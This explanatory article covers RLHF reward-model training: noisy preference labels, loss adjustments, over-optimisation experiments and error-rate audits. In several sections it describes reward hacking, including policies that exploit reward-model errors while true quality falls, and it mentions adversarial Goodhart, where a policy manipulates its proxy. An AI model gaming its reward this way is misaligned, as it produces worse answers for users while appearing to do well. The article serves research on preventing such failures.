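# Weighting reward-model training by data quality, and the drift of proxy rewards from the intended goal

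## What is a reward model, and why is its score only a proxy?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number rating how good the answer is. Developers of language models use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, the reward model learns from those marks to score any answer, and the language model then trains to write answers that score well. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this approach is attractive because people can tell a good reply from a bad one fairly easily, but nobody can write down a formula for what people want from a reply.

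Many of the comparisons used to train a reward model are wrong or nearly random, and the model learns from those too. Even with sound comparisons, the score only correlates with what people want, so a language model trained hard enough against it can keep raising the score while its answers get worse. Researchers have tried to address this by estimating how reliable each comparison is and giving doubtful ones less weight or using them differently. How much this can help depends on details of the training process, which are easiest to follow with an example.

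### One prompt through three stages

*Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives a real preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two answers and a label recording which answer the annotator preferred. The prompt is "How do you study for a test efficiently?" The label favours an answer that reads, in full, "That's a tough one" over a paragraph that advises breaking the material into parts, setting aside time each day, avoiding distractions and getting enough rest.

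Training starts from a language model that has only learned to continue text. In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to prompts and the model learns to imitate them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, with about 40 contractors and some 13,000 prompts. A contractor who got the study question would presumably have written something like the paragraph of advice. The fine-tuned model can then produce similar replies, but also many worse ones.

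In the next step, reward modelling, the fine-tuned model writes several answers to each prompt and annotators rank them. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Their reward model was a language model whose final layer they replaced with one that outputs a single number. They trained it on the pairs until the preferred answers tended to score higher. For the study question, training on the label raises the score of "That's a tough one." and lowers the score of the paragraph.

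In policy optimisation, the language model (the "policy") writes answers to a further set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The 31,000 prompts that OpenAI used for this stage had no human labels, so whether the policy learns to advise students or dismiss them depends on what the reward model learned from the comparisons.

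### The two formulas

Getting from comparisons to scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(a) is the score of answer a, and the sigmoid function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 3 points gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose the zero point themselves, and they set it at the average score of the human-written answers.

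The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigns to the recorded label:

loss = −log σ(d), where d = r(labelled better) − r(labelled worse)

A pair with a score difference of d = 3 has a loss of 0.05, and a pair with d = −3 has a loss of 3.05. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is logistic regression on score differences. It treats Bradley-Terry as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process, useful because the loss is simple even though it doesn't capture everything that affects a preference.

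The policy has a different objective. It maximises the average, over the answers it writes, of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y for prompt x, and π₀ is the same probability under the fine-tuned model it started from. The average of that log ratio is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the price of moving. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become a hundred times likelier than it was loses 0.46 points. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the answers varied, and it keeps them in the region where the reward model is accurate. How much protection it buys is less clear. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that in their setting it had much the same effect as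 stopping the training early.

Best-of-N sampling also uses a reward model, but without training the policy any further. It draws N answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. This too moves the output away from the starting model, by a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.6 for four answers and 5.9 for a thousand. The distance therefore grows slowly with N. If the draws are the two answers to the study question, best-of-2 returns the one the reward model rates higher.

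### What the score stands in for

The proxy reward is the score that training maximises. Checking it against what people want is expensive because it requires many new human judgements, so experimenters usually use a substitute for people. Gao and colleagues treated the scores of one large reward model as the truth, used that model to label pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. The large model's scores are then the gold reward, a stand-in for true preferences that experimenters can check as often as they like. Over-optimisation occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls.

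Over-optimisation differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. In over-optimisation, Lambert notes, the policy gets better at earning the proxy reward on new prompts as well as old ones, but that reward doesn't fully capture the intended goal. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

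A reward model learns its score from annotators' records of what people want, so the score can differ from what people want for two reasons. The labelling gap is the difference between what people want and what the annotators recorded, and the learning gap is the difference between what the annotators recorded and the score the model learned.

Simple mistakes, like the label on the study question, are only part of the labelling gap. OpenAI's contractors had to guess what users wanted because they had not written the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues claim alignment only with the stated preferences of a specific group of people, mostly their labelers and researchers. The label format also loses information. Lambert observes that a "chosen" answer is only better than the alternative shown (both may be wrong), and that developers commonly reduce graded judgements, such as "much better" or "slightly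 better", to a bare choice before training. Even careful annotators can produce wrong labels, because under the Bradley-Terry model the choice between two similar answers is close to random. When *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew simulated labels from that model, 33.6% of them contradicted the noiseless order.

Because of the learning gap, reward models predict people's choices imperfectly. The InstructGPT reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators whose labels they had trained on, and 69.6% of those made by held-out annotators. Annotators agreed with one another at about the same rate, so much of the shortfall may come from the labels. But some of the gap would remain even if the labels recorded people's preferences perfectly. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices, and *Attention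 Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that the fitted scores then depend on which pairs the developers sampled, and how often. The paper constructs a case in which the fitted scores rank B above A, although people would favour A on reflection.

The learning gap can also help. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same preference data and used each to score the two answers to the study question. On average, the paragraph of advice scored 5.86 points higher than "That's a tough one.", even though the label preferred the latter. The models had evidently learned enough about good answers from the other pairs to outweigh this one. Wang and colleagues define a pair's preference strength as the estimated size of the quality difference in favour of the labelled answer, so this pair's is −5.86. A strongly negative value suggests that the label is wrong.

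Policy optimisation makes whatever remains of both gaps matter more, because it selects for answers that score well, including those that score well by mistake. It also produces answers unlike any the annotators saw. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) say that this shift makes the reward model's errors worse.

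### Why a wrong label pulls so hard

The loss for one pair is −log σ(d), which equals log(1 + e^(−d)). Its derivative with respect to the score difference is

−e^(−d) / (1 + e^(−d)) = σ(d) − 1

Training moves against the derivative, so each pair pushes its own d upwards with a force of 1 − σ(d), which is also the probability that the reward model currently assigns to the label being reversed. The force is 0.05 for a pair that the model gets right by 3 points, 0.5 for a pair with level scores, and 0.95 for a pair that it gets wrong by 3 points, about twenty times the first. For the study question, where d is −5.86, the force is 0.997, close to the maximum of 1.

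When the labels are correct, this weighting is desirable because it focuses training on the pairs the model gets wrong. It may even be necessary. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, has a weighting of the same form in its gradient, and its experiments suggest that removing the weighting can make the language model degenerate.

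When a label is wrong, the same force pushes the reward model in the wrong direction, as *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) notes of Bradley-Terry training in general. Suppose ten of a hundred pairs are mislabelled, and the model is learning a general rule that puts the truly better answer ahead by the same gap in every pair. At the start the gap is zero and every pair pulls with 0.5, so the correct labels win by 45 to 5. When the gap reaches 2.2 points, the ninety correct pairs pull with 0.1 each and the ten wrong ones with 0.9 each, so the two sides balance at 9. At a gap of 3, the wrong labels would win by 9.5 to 4.3. The general rule therefore stops improving at about 2.2 points, and the remaining way to lower the loss is to memorise the ten wrong pairs as exceptions.

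The basic reason to treat data differently by quality is that, late in training, mislabelled pairs can contribute most of the gradient even though they are a small part of the data. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* for reward models that learn from ratings of single answers. They split the expected loss on an example into a part from the true rating and a part from erroneous ones, weighted by the chance of an error. When that chance is high, the erroneous part determines the direction of learning.

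The dominance of wrong labels is a derived result, and two things complicate it in practice. First, a correctly labelled pair that is difficult for the model also has a negative d and pulls exactly as hard as a mislabelled one, so the loss can't distinguish them. Second, the forces above act on the score difference, whereas training changes the network's parameters. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) show in *When Distance Distracts* that the size of the parameter update also grows with the distance between the network's internal representations of the two answers. Among pairs with nearly the same d, those with more distant representations received systematically larger updates. For example, a refusal paired with a compliant answer gets a large update, while two near-identical programs, one with a fatal bug, get a small one. The representations of the shrug and the paragraph of advice are probably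 far apart, which would make that wrong label even more harmful.

### Four adjustments

If a signal roughly indicates how much to trust each label, or how large the quality difference is, there are four ways to use it.

One can drop the pair. The method of Pan and colleagues does the equivalent for ratings, leaving out examples whose rating clashes with those of similar answers. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) kept only the half of the pairs with the lowest loss, and a policy trained with the resulting reward model did better than one trained with a reward model that used the full dataset. However, dropping pairs also removes difficult but correct ones.

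Weighting a pair means multiplying its loss by a data weight. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a weight of 1, 3 or 10 in one of its losses, depending on how far apart the two answers are in quality. This weight reflects the size of the difference, not confidence in the label, so the loss from a mislabelled pair with a weight of 10 would count ten times as much as it would with a weight of 1.

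One can soften a preference label or flip it. A soft label replaces certainty that the recorded preference is right with a probability p between 0 and 1, and the force becomes p − σ(d). With p = 0.9, the force is zero when the preferred answer scores 2.2 points higher, and a larger gap pulls the scores back together. The loss can then never reach zero, and *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) credits this with keeping the reward model from relying on surface patterns. Setting p to 0 flips the label. For the study question, that cuts the force from 0.997 to 0.003, because the reward model already ranks the answers that way. Setting p to 0.5 would still pull the two scores together with a force of about 0.5, so it is not a mild version of dropping the pair.

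The last option is to change the margin m, the lead in score that the preferred answer must reach. The loss becomes −log σ(d − m), where d is the actual lead. With a margin of 3, a pair whose preferred answer leads by 3 points has the same gradient as a tied pair with no margin. The margin has to be inside the sigmoid. Wang and colleagues print it outside the logarithm, where it is a constant and doesn't affect the gradient.

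The table shows the force for one pair in which the model scores the response labelled as better 3 points above the other, and one in which it scores that response 3 points below. A positive force pushes the model towards the recorded label, and a negative force pushes it away.

| Adjustment | Right by 3 | Wrong by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Drop | 0 | 0 |
| Weight of 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
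| Soft label of 0.8 | −0.15 | 0.75 |
| Flipped label | −0.95 | −0.05 |
| Margin of 1 | 0.12 | 0.98 |

A positive margin slightly strengthens the effect of a wrong label on training, so it is best used on pairs whose labels are already trustworthy. Flipping a correct label does the most harm of anything in the table, because a pair that had almost no effect now trains the model in the wrong direction at nearly full strength.

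## What happens when a language model is optimised against a proxy reward?

Dropping a pair or softening its label changes the reward model. Whether this also improves the language model depends on the next stage, which optimises the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers had often seen over-optimisation at this stage before Gao and colleagues measured it systematically, using a design that later experiments also use.

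### The gold-model experiment

The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues held back a tenth of them for testing. The proxies were reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on the remaining labels. They then optimised policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the proxies, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold reward as the KL divergence grew. They set the starting policy's average score to 0 and scaled the gold reward so that one point is one standard deviation.

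The gold model always picked the answer it scored higher, so the labels contained no noise and there was no labelling gap. The gold reward still rose and then fell, which shows that the learning gap alone can cause over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their set-up is that it leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people intended, which would be an additional source of error.

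One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the highest-scoring by a small proxy of 12 million parameters was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, and the gold score was back up to 0.55. Results for single questions are erratic, and the smooth rise and fall in gold score appears only in averages over many questions.

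Larger proxies and more data both gave higher gold rewards, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Going over the same data again didn't help. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons left the test loss at 0.684, close to the 0.693 expected from guessing, while one pass over 8,000 comparisons reduced it to 0.655. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it started from a better position, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

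Adding a KL penalty, which is standard practice, let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at any given KL divergence but did not change the gold reward at that divergence. The penalty therefore widened the gap between the two rewards, and it helped only in the way that stopping early would. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could depend on the training settings.

### Where the gold reward peaks

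Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. Gao and colleagues found that these two curves fit the gold reward R:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α governs the early gains and β the eventual decline, and each method has its own values for them. The peak is where the derivative is zero. For best-of-N, this means α − 2βd = 0. For reinforcement learning, it means α − β log d − β = 0, so log d = α/β − 1. Substituting this value of d into the method's original formula gives the height of the peak.

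| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α / 2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α² / 4β | β e^(α/β − 1) |
| d at which all gains are gone | α / β | e^(α/β) |

(The paper labels a plot of maximum best-of-N scores with α/2β, but that is where the peak lies, not how high it is.)

With made-up coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 and takes about 1,400 draws. With 60,000 draws, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, the gold reward would be 1.16. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion draws. Best-of-N can therefore over-optimise, but with coefficients like these, severe over-optimisation would take an impractical number of draws.

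Nothing similar slows reinforcement learning, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold reward peaks at 1.79 when the KL divergence is 20, and falls back to zero at 148. However, Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve answers and to make them worse, so the same KL divergence can reflect very different amounts of optimisation in the two methods.

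The height of the reinforcement-learning peak is very sensitive to β. Lowering β from 0.4 to 0.35 raises the peak by a quarter, from 1.79 to 2.24. In the experiments, α for reinforcement learning was nearly the same for proxy reward models of all sizes, while β shrank smoothly as they grew, so a larger reward model helped mainly by postponing the decline.

Both formulas are empirical fits. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data with up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start of training.

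### How much can more comparisons help?

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they prove that the gain in gold reward over the starting policy is at most

σ √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

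The proof uses a simplified setting with a large pool of possible answers. Their gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The choice of pairs to compare and the starting policy are both independent of the rewards, so the starting policy gets the average reward.

The K in the bound limits how far the policy can move from the starting policy, measured by KL divergence. Under the starting policy, the reward of the chosen answer follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Raising the mean of that distribution by g requires a KL divergence of at least g²/2σ², so a limit of K allows the mean reward to rise by at most σ√(2K), however much information the policy has. For example, when K is 8, the mean reward can rise by at most four standard deviations.

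The term with M reflects the limited information in the comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, about 2pM of which are relevant to a given prompt. The labels contain no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is the average. Even given the exact reward of every compared answer, the policy could do no better than choose the best of those 2pM, and the expected maximum of m normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log m).

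The lower of the two limits applies, and a policy can get close to it. If the M comparisons cover every pair within a set of about √(2M) answers, they determine the full order of that set. Choosing the best relevant answer then comes within a factor of about √2 of the bound, provided both limits are large.

Aouad and colleagues fitted the curve a + b√(log M) to their reward measurements, where M is the number of comparisons. The logarithm means that extra data has little effect. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises log M from 10.3 to 12.6 and its square root from 3.21 to 3.55, an increase of 11% for ten times the data. Going from 600 to 300,000 raises the square root by 40%. The reward itself may grow by a different percentage because of the intercept, a.

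For those measurements, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of answers written by a 4-billion-parameter model, 300 pairs for each of 1,000 prompts. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They ran best-of-N on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in that peak, √M for 80.3% and M for 57.1%. Log M accounted for 99.0%, which their statistical test couldn't distinguish from the result for √(log M). For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fit better than log M by the same test.

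They repeated the experiment for the 0.6B and 1.7B proxies with the simulated noisy labels, 33.6% of which were reversed. The square-root curve still fitted well under best-of-N, at 95.1% and 96.3%, though log M fitted slightly better for the smaller proxy. These percentages describe the curve's shape, not its height, so they don't show how much the noise lowered the gold reward.

The theory gives a reason to expect the same shape when labels are noisy. In the proof for noisy labels, each answer's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins, and random errors average out over many comparisons. With limited data, noise can reduce the gain that the proof guarantees, but the growth rate stays the same, and with enough comparisons the loss becomes negligible. The argument requires that errors are independent and that labels favour the better answer on balance, so it does not cover annotators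 who consistently prefer the longer answer. The experiment was harder than the proof in one respect, because each answer appeared in only one pair and any averaging had to come from the network's ability to generalise.

I would put less weight on the match between theory and experiment than the good fits suggest.

The largest best-of-N run used 8,192 draws, a KL divergence of 8. In the theory, the limit on movement would dominate long before 300,000 comparisons unless p is below about 0.5%, and nobody has measured p. Aouad and colleagues also used only mild optimisation methods: best-of-N and exponential tilting, which reweights a fixed pool of answers so that high-scoring ones count for more. Both methods only choose among answers that the starting model has already written. Aouad and colleagues left policy training, which can produce answers that the starting model would almost never write,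 for future work.

### A plateau or a decline?

The theory explains why gains level off but not why they reverse. Its proxy reward for an answer is the posterior mean, the expected gold reward given all the labels. This proxy already accounts for weak evidence, because an answer with few or contradictory comparisons gets a score near the average. As a result, the expected gold reward of the policy's chosen answer equals its expected proxy reward. A larger KL budget can't lower the best achievable proxy reward, so it can't lower the gold reward either. Both stay flat once the labels provide no more information. Aouad and colleagues warn that a budget growing faster than log(pM) risks over-optimisation, but in their model the extra budget would have no effect on the gold reward.

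Policies trained against real reward models, which aren't posterior means, do get worse. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies with judges, language models that read two stories and name the better one. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge labelled pairs of human-written stories, and smaller judges learned from its labels. Each policy then repeatedly wrote two stories for a prompt, a small judge picked one, and online direct preference optimization made stories like the chosen one more likely.

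One policy was trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge that had been trained on gold labels and reasons before giving its verdict. The policy's gold rating, an Elo score computed from pairwise contests, peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. A policy trained for just as long with an off-the-shelf version of the same judge ended at 542. Training the judge on gold labels raised the peak but left the final policy slightly worse. The gold judge is also fallible, agreeing with 79% of held-out labels derived from readers' votes, and nobody compared its verdicts on the policy's own stories with human judgments.

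### Lucky errors and unfamiliar answers

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four ways in which optimising a measure can go wrong. They call the mildest regressional Goodhart. If the proxy reward is the gold reward plus random error, then the answers with the highest proxy rewards are partly good and partly lucky. When the gold reward and the error are independent and normally distributed, and both average zero, Gao and colleagues show that

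expected gold reward = proxy reward × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error))

With equal variances, an answer with a proxy reward of 4 has an expected gold reward of 2. If the error has three times the variance of the gold reward, the expected gold reward is 1. Cleaner labels can help by shrinking the error. But under these assumptions the expected gold reward always rises with the proxy reward, only more slowly, so regressional Goodhart can't produce the decline. *Embedded Agency (2019)* calls it the easiest variant to beat, since Bayesian reasoning corrects for it. Using the posterior mean as the proxy makes this correction.

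In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the policy into a region where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model could learn to reward length without limit, and the policy would then write answers far longer than any the annotators saw. Gao and colleagues expect this variant to be the main cause of the falling gold reward and interpret β as a measure of it, but they didn't test this interpretation of the curves separately.

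If it is right, new comparisons of the policy's current answers should help. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run of total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the final gold reward. For the reinforcement-learning example above, two rounds would add 1.24 to the peak of 1.79. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the rounds' distances sum to the total.

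In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, a judge's accuracy on familiar answers was a poor guide to how well it worked as a training reward. Judges that reason first were more accurate on the fixed set of human-written stories at every size. But policies trained against judges that answer immediately reached higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

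Causal Goodhart involves features that correlate with quality but don't cause it. For example, informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, and warned that their curves might no longer hold once models became capable of it.

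True quality can also decline when the answers are familiar. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which errors average zero at every level of quality but affect only middling answers, those within one standard deviation of the average. True quality follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 to the middling answers and scores the rest exactly right. Accepting only answers that score above 1 gives an average true quality of 0.74. Raising the threshold to 4 lowers that to 0.32, because almost all the accepted answers are then middling ones with large positive errors. (Kwa et al. write that the average tends to 0 as the threshold keeps rising. It actually tends to 1, the top of the middling range, so quality is still capped.) The harm errors do therefore depends on which answers they affect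 as well as on how large they are.

### Can a proxy be safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy "unhackable" if switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward. They prove that, when all policies are allowed, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward or one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

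The condition is stricter than ranking every answer correctly. Suppose three answers are truly worth 3, 2 and 0, and the reward model scores them 3, 1 and 0, which keeps them in the right order. If a policy switches from always giving the middle answer to choosing between the best and the worst with equal probability, its proxy reward rises from 1 to 1.5 while its true reward falls from 2 to 1.5. Labels that record only which answer won can't rule this out, because the error is in the size of the gaps between scores.

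The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Expected reward is then a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, and two such sums with different weights always rank some pair of policies differently. This remains true even among policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy.

Restricting the policies to a finite list can make a proxy unhackable. Suppose a robot can only choose which rooms to clean, out of three that are equally valuable. A proxy that rewards cleaning two of the rooms is then unhackable. Rewarding only the attic would still make the proxy hackable, because it would score cleaning the attic alone higher than cleaning both other rooms.

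Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict, and that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. In the three-answer example, for instance, a policy that keeps maximising the proxy ends up always giving the best answer. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a more practical test. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under the starting policy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the starting policy. By that standard a policy may lose some of its gains without hacking, so a fall from the peak in the experiments of Gao and colleagues would count as hacking only once the gold reward dropped below zero.

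### When the KL penalty offers no protection

Kwa and colleagues prove that keeping the policy close to where it started, as a fallback for a proxy that can't be made safe everywhere, can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Errors are heavy-tailed when the probability of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose that under the starting policy the chance of a proxy score above t is 1/t³, so one answer in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average proxy reward by about 15 points at a KL divergence of only 0.15. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the KL penalty is 0.015 points. Producing answers that score above a million once in 100,000 times gives the same 15-point gain at a KL divergence of 0.0003. If the chance of a score above t were e^(−t) instead, each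 policy would gain about 10 points at a KL divergence of about 10.

Such a policy hardly differs from the starting one, so its answers are hardly any better. If true quality is light-tailed, the policy's average gain in quality goes to zero as the KL divergence does, while the proxy reward can be arbitrarily high. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Their proof doesn't require the errors to be independent of quality, but it shows only that such policies exist, not that training finds them. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) similarly proves that the tail of the gap between measure and goal determines whether over-optimisation is merely useless or actively harmful.

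Kwa and colleagues also show a more reassuring result, under stronger assumptions. If the proxy reward's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty lets true quality grow without bound.

To test which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 answers from a chat model looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. They also searched for text that would score extremely well. Using the best text they found 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13 and raised the reward by less than 0.03 points. However, two models are a small sample, and a stronger search might have found a more serious exploit.

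Gao and colleagues observed over-optimisation, although light tails alone would suggest that it shouldn't happen. Kwa and colleagues think it probably happened because errors and quality aren't independent, since the features that earn undeserved reward also tend to make answers worse. Capping the reward would remove heavy tails but leave that dependence in place.

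## How much of the preference data is wrong, and in what ways?

Two figures cited for the quality of preference data are not error rates, as the original studies make clear. Recent papers often put the share of wrong labels at 20 to 40%, and *Two Minds Better Than One* gives that range for open-source preference data. It also reports that annotators agree with each other only 60 to 70% of the time.

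### Where the usual figures come from

Wang and colleagues attribute the 60 to 70% figure to OpenAI and Anthropic, and describe it as agreement among crowdworkers. OpenAI's figure comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which contractors comparing summaries of Reddit posts agreed with each other 72% of the time, slightly above the quoted range. Anthropic's figure, about 63%, comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). It measures how often crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers, not with each other, on about 320 pairs.

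Agreement varies a lot with the task. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), hired labelers matched OpenAI's researchers on only 38% of sentiment comparisons and 46% of summaries, though guessing among the four answers would have given 25%. The researchers matched each other only about 60% of the time, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Annotators for the benchmark *RMB* (2024) agreed on 70% of judgements about helpfulness and 86% about harmlessness. In *HREF* (2024), agreement averaged 67% and ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task. Labelers can also agree often without having been screened. Ouyang and colleagues found 77.3% agreement among labelers who had never taken a screening test and 72.6% among a separate group who had passed it.

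*Two Minds Better Than One* cites three papers for the 20 to 40% range. One of them, *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), proposes a correction to the reward during policy training and gives labelling errors as a motive. The range appears in the abstract of *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), which collects noise rates from earlier work. Most of those rates are for reward models and AI judges, so they reflect how badly a model predicts human labels. The only rate for labels made by people is 19 to 37%, which the paper attributes to crowd workers.

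That entry leads to the third paper, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), in which 58 raters, mostly graduate students, compared chatbots for a benchmark. Pairs of raters agreed 81% of the time excluding ties and 63% including them, so they disagreed 19% and 37% of the time. The higher figure therefore includes as noise the cases where one rater called a tie and another saw a slight winner.

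### Why disagreement is not an error rate

Suppose that every pair has one right answer, and that each annotator independently misses it with probability e. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

A = (1 − e)² + e², which gives e = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2

For OpenAI's 72% agreement rate, the error rate e is 17%. The disagreement rate is higher, at 28%, because a mistake by either annotator can cause a disagreement. The graduate students' 81% agreement rate would mean an error rate of 11%.

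Other assumptions fit the same 72% equally well:

| Assumption | Agreement | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 44% of pairs are obvious, and the rest are exact ties decided at random | 72% | 0% |
| Every label has an independent 17% chance of being wrong | 72% | 17% |
| Everyone is wrong on 20% of pairs, and independently wrong 22.6% of the time on the rest | 72% | 38% |

OpenAI's summarisation data allows a rough check. Taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Exact ties can't explain all the disagreement, because each label on a tie is a coin flip, and the majority of three coin flips is still a coin flip. If the researchers made the same kinds of error as the labelers, the second row predicts a rise to 78% and the third a rise to 76%. Both are close to the observed 77%, so the vote can't distinguish an error rate of 17% from one of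 38%.

OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time when working alone, and about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Much of the initial disagreement probably came from oversights or different readings of the task, although discussion can also make people conform.

### Audits of public datasets

Attempts to find the wrong labels directly also give widely different results, even for one dataset. HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released with its 2022 paper, is the best example because researchers were still auditing it in 2026.

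Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a program that uses a model's predictions to flag labels that look wrong, on HH-RLHF, and it flagged 39%. The figure was 48% for SHP, another set of human preferences, but only 6.1% for UltraFeedback, whose labels came from a language model, and 3.6% for HelpSteer, whose labels came from people. The flags apply to single answers, and nobody confirmed them by hand. HH-RLHF contains comparisons, so the researchers apparently had to treat each preferred answer as good and each rejected one as bad. A rejected answer may still be good, which could account for many of the flags.

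Wang and colleagues averaged the preferences of ten reward models and found that the average favored the rejected answer in about 25% of the HH-RLHF training pairs. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) also found that an independent reward model contradicted a "non-negligible" number of labels in several open datasets. Some of these disagreements may be errors by the reward models rather than wrong labels.

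*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) gives the most cautious count. It used a statistical measure to pick out 450 suspicious pairs from the 8,552 in the HH-RLHF test set. One language model judged 191 of their labels to be wrong, which is 2.2% of the test set. At least two of three models agreed on 118, and all three on only 38, so the count depends heavily on how strict the audit is. The true number of errors could be far higher because nobody checked the other 8,102 pairs.

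### Kinds of defect

Some wrong labels are random slips, such as misclicks or lapses of attention. The label that favours "That's a tough one." over a paragraph of study advice is probably one of these. Task design can also make slips more likely. Anthropic asked crowdworkers to choose the better answer when collecting helpfulness data, but the more harmful one when collecting harmlessness data. *Two Minds Better Than One* includes an HH-RLHF pair in which a user asks for a good place to hide evidence. The preferred answer offers tips, and the rejected one declines. This label could have come from a worker who forgot that the task was reversed, or from one who was judging helpfulness and deliberately chose the tips.

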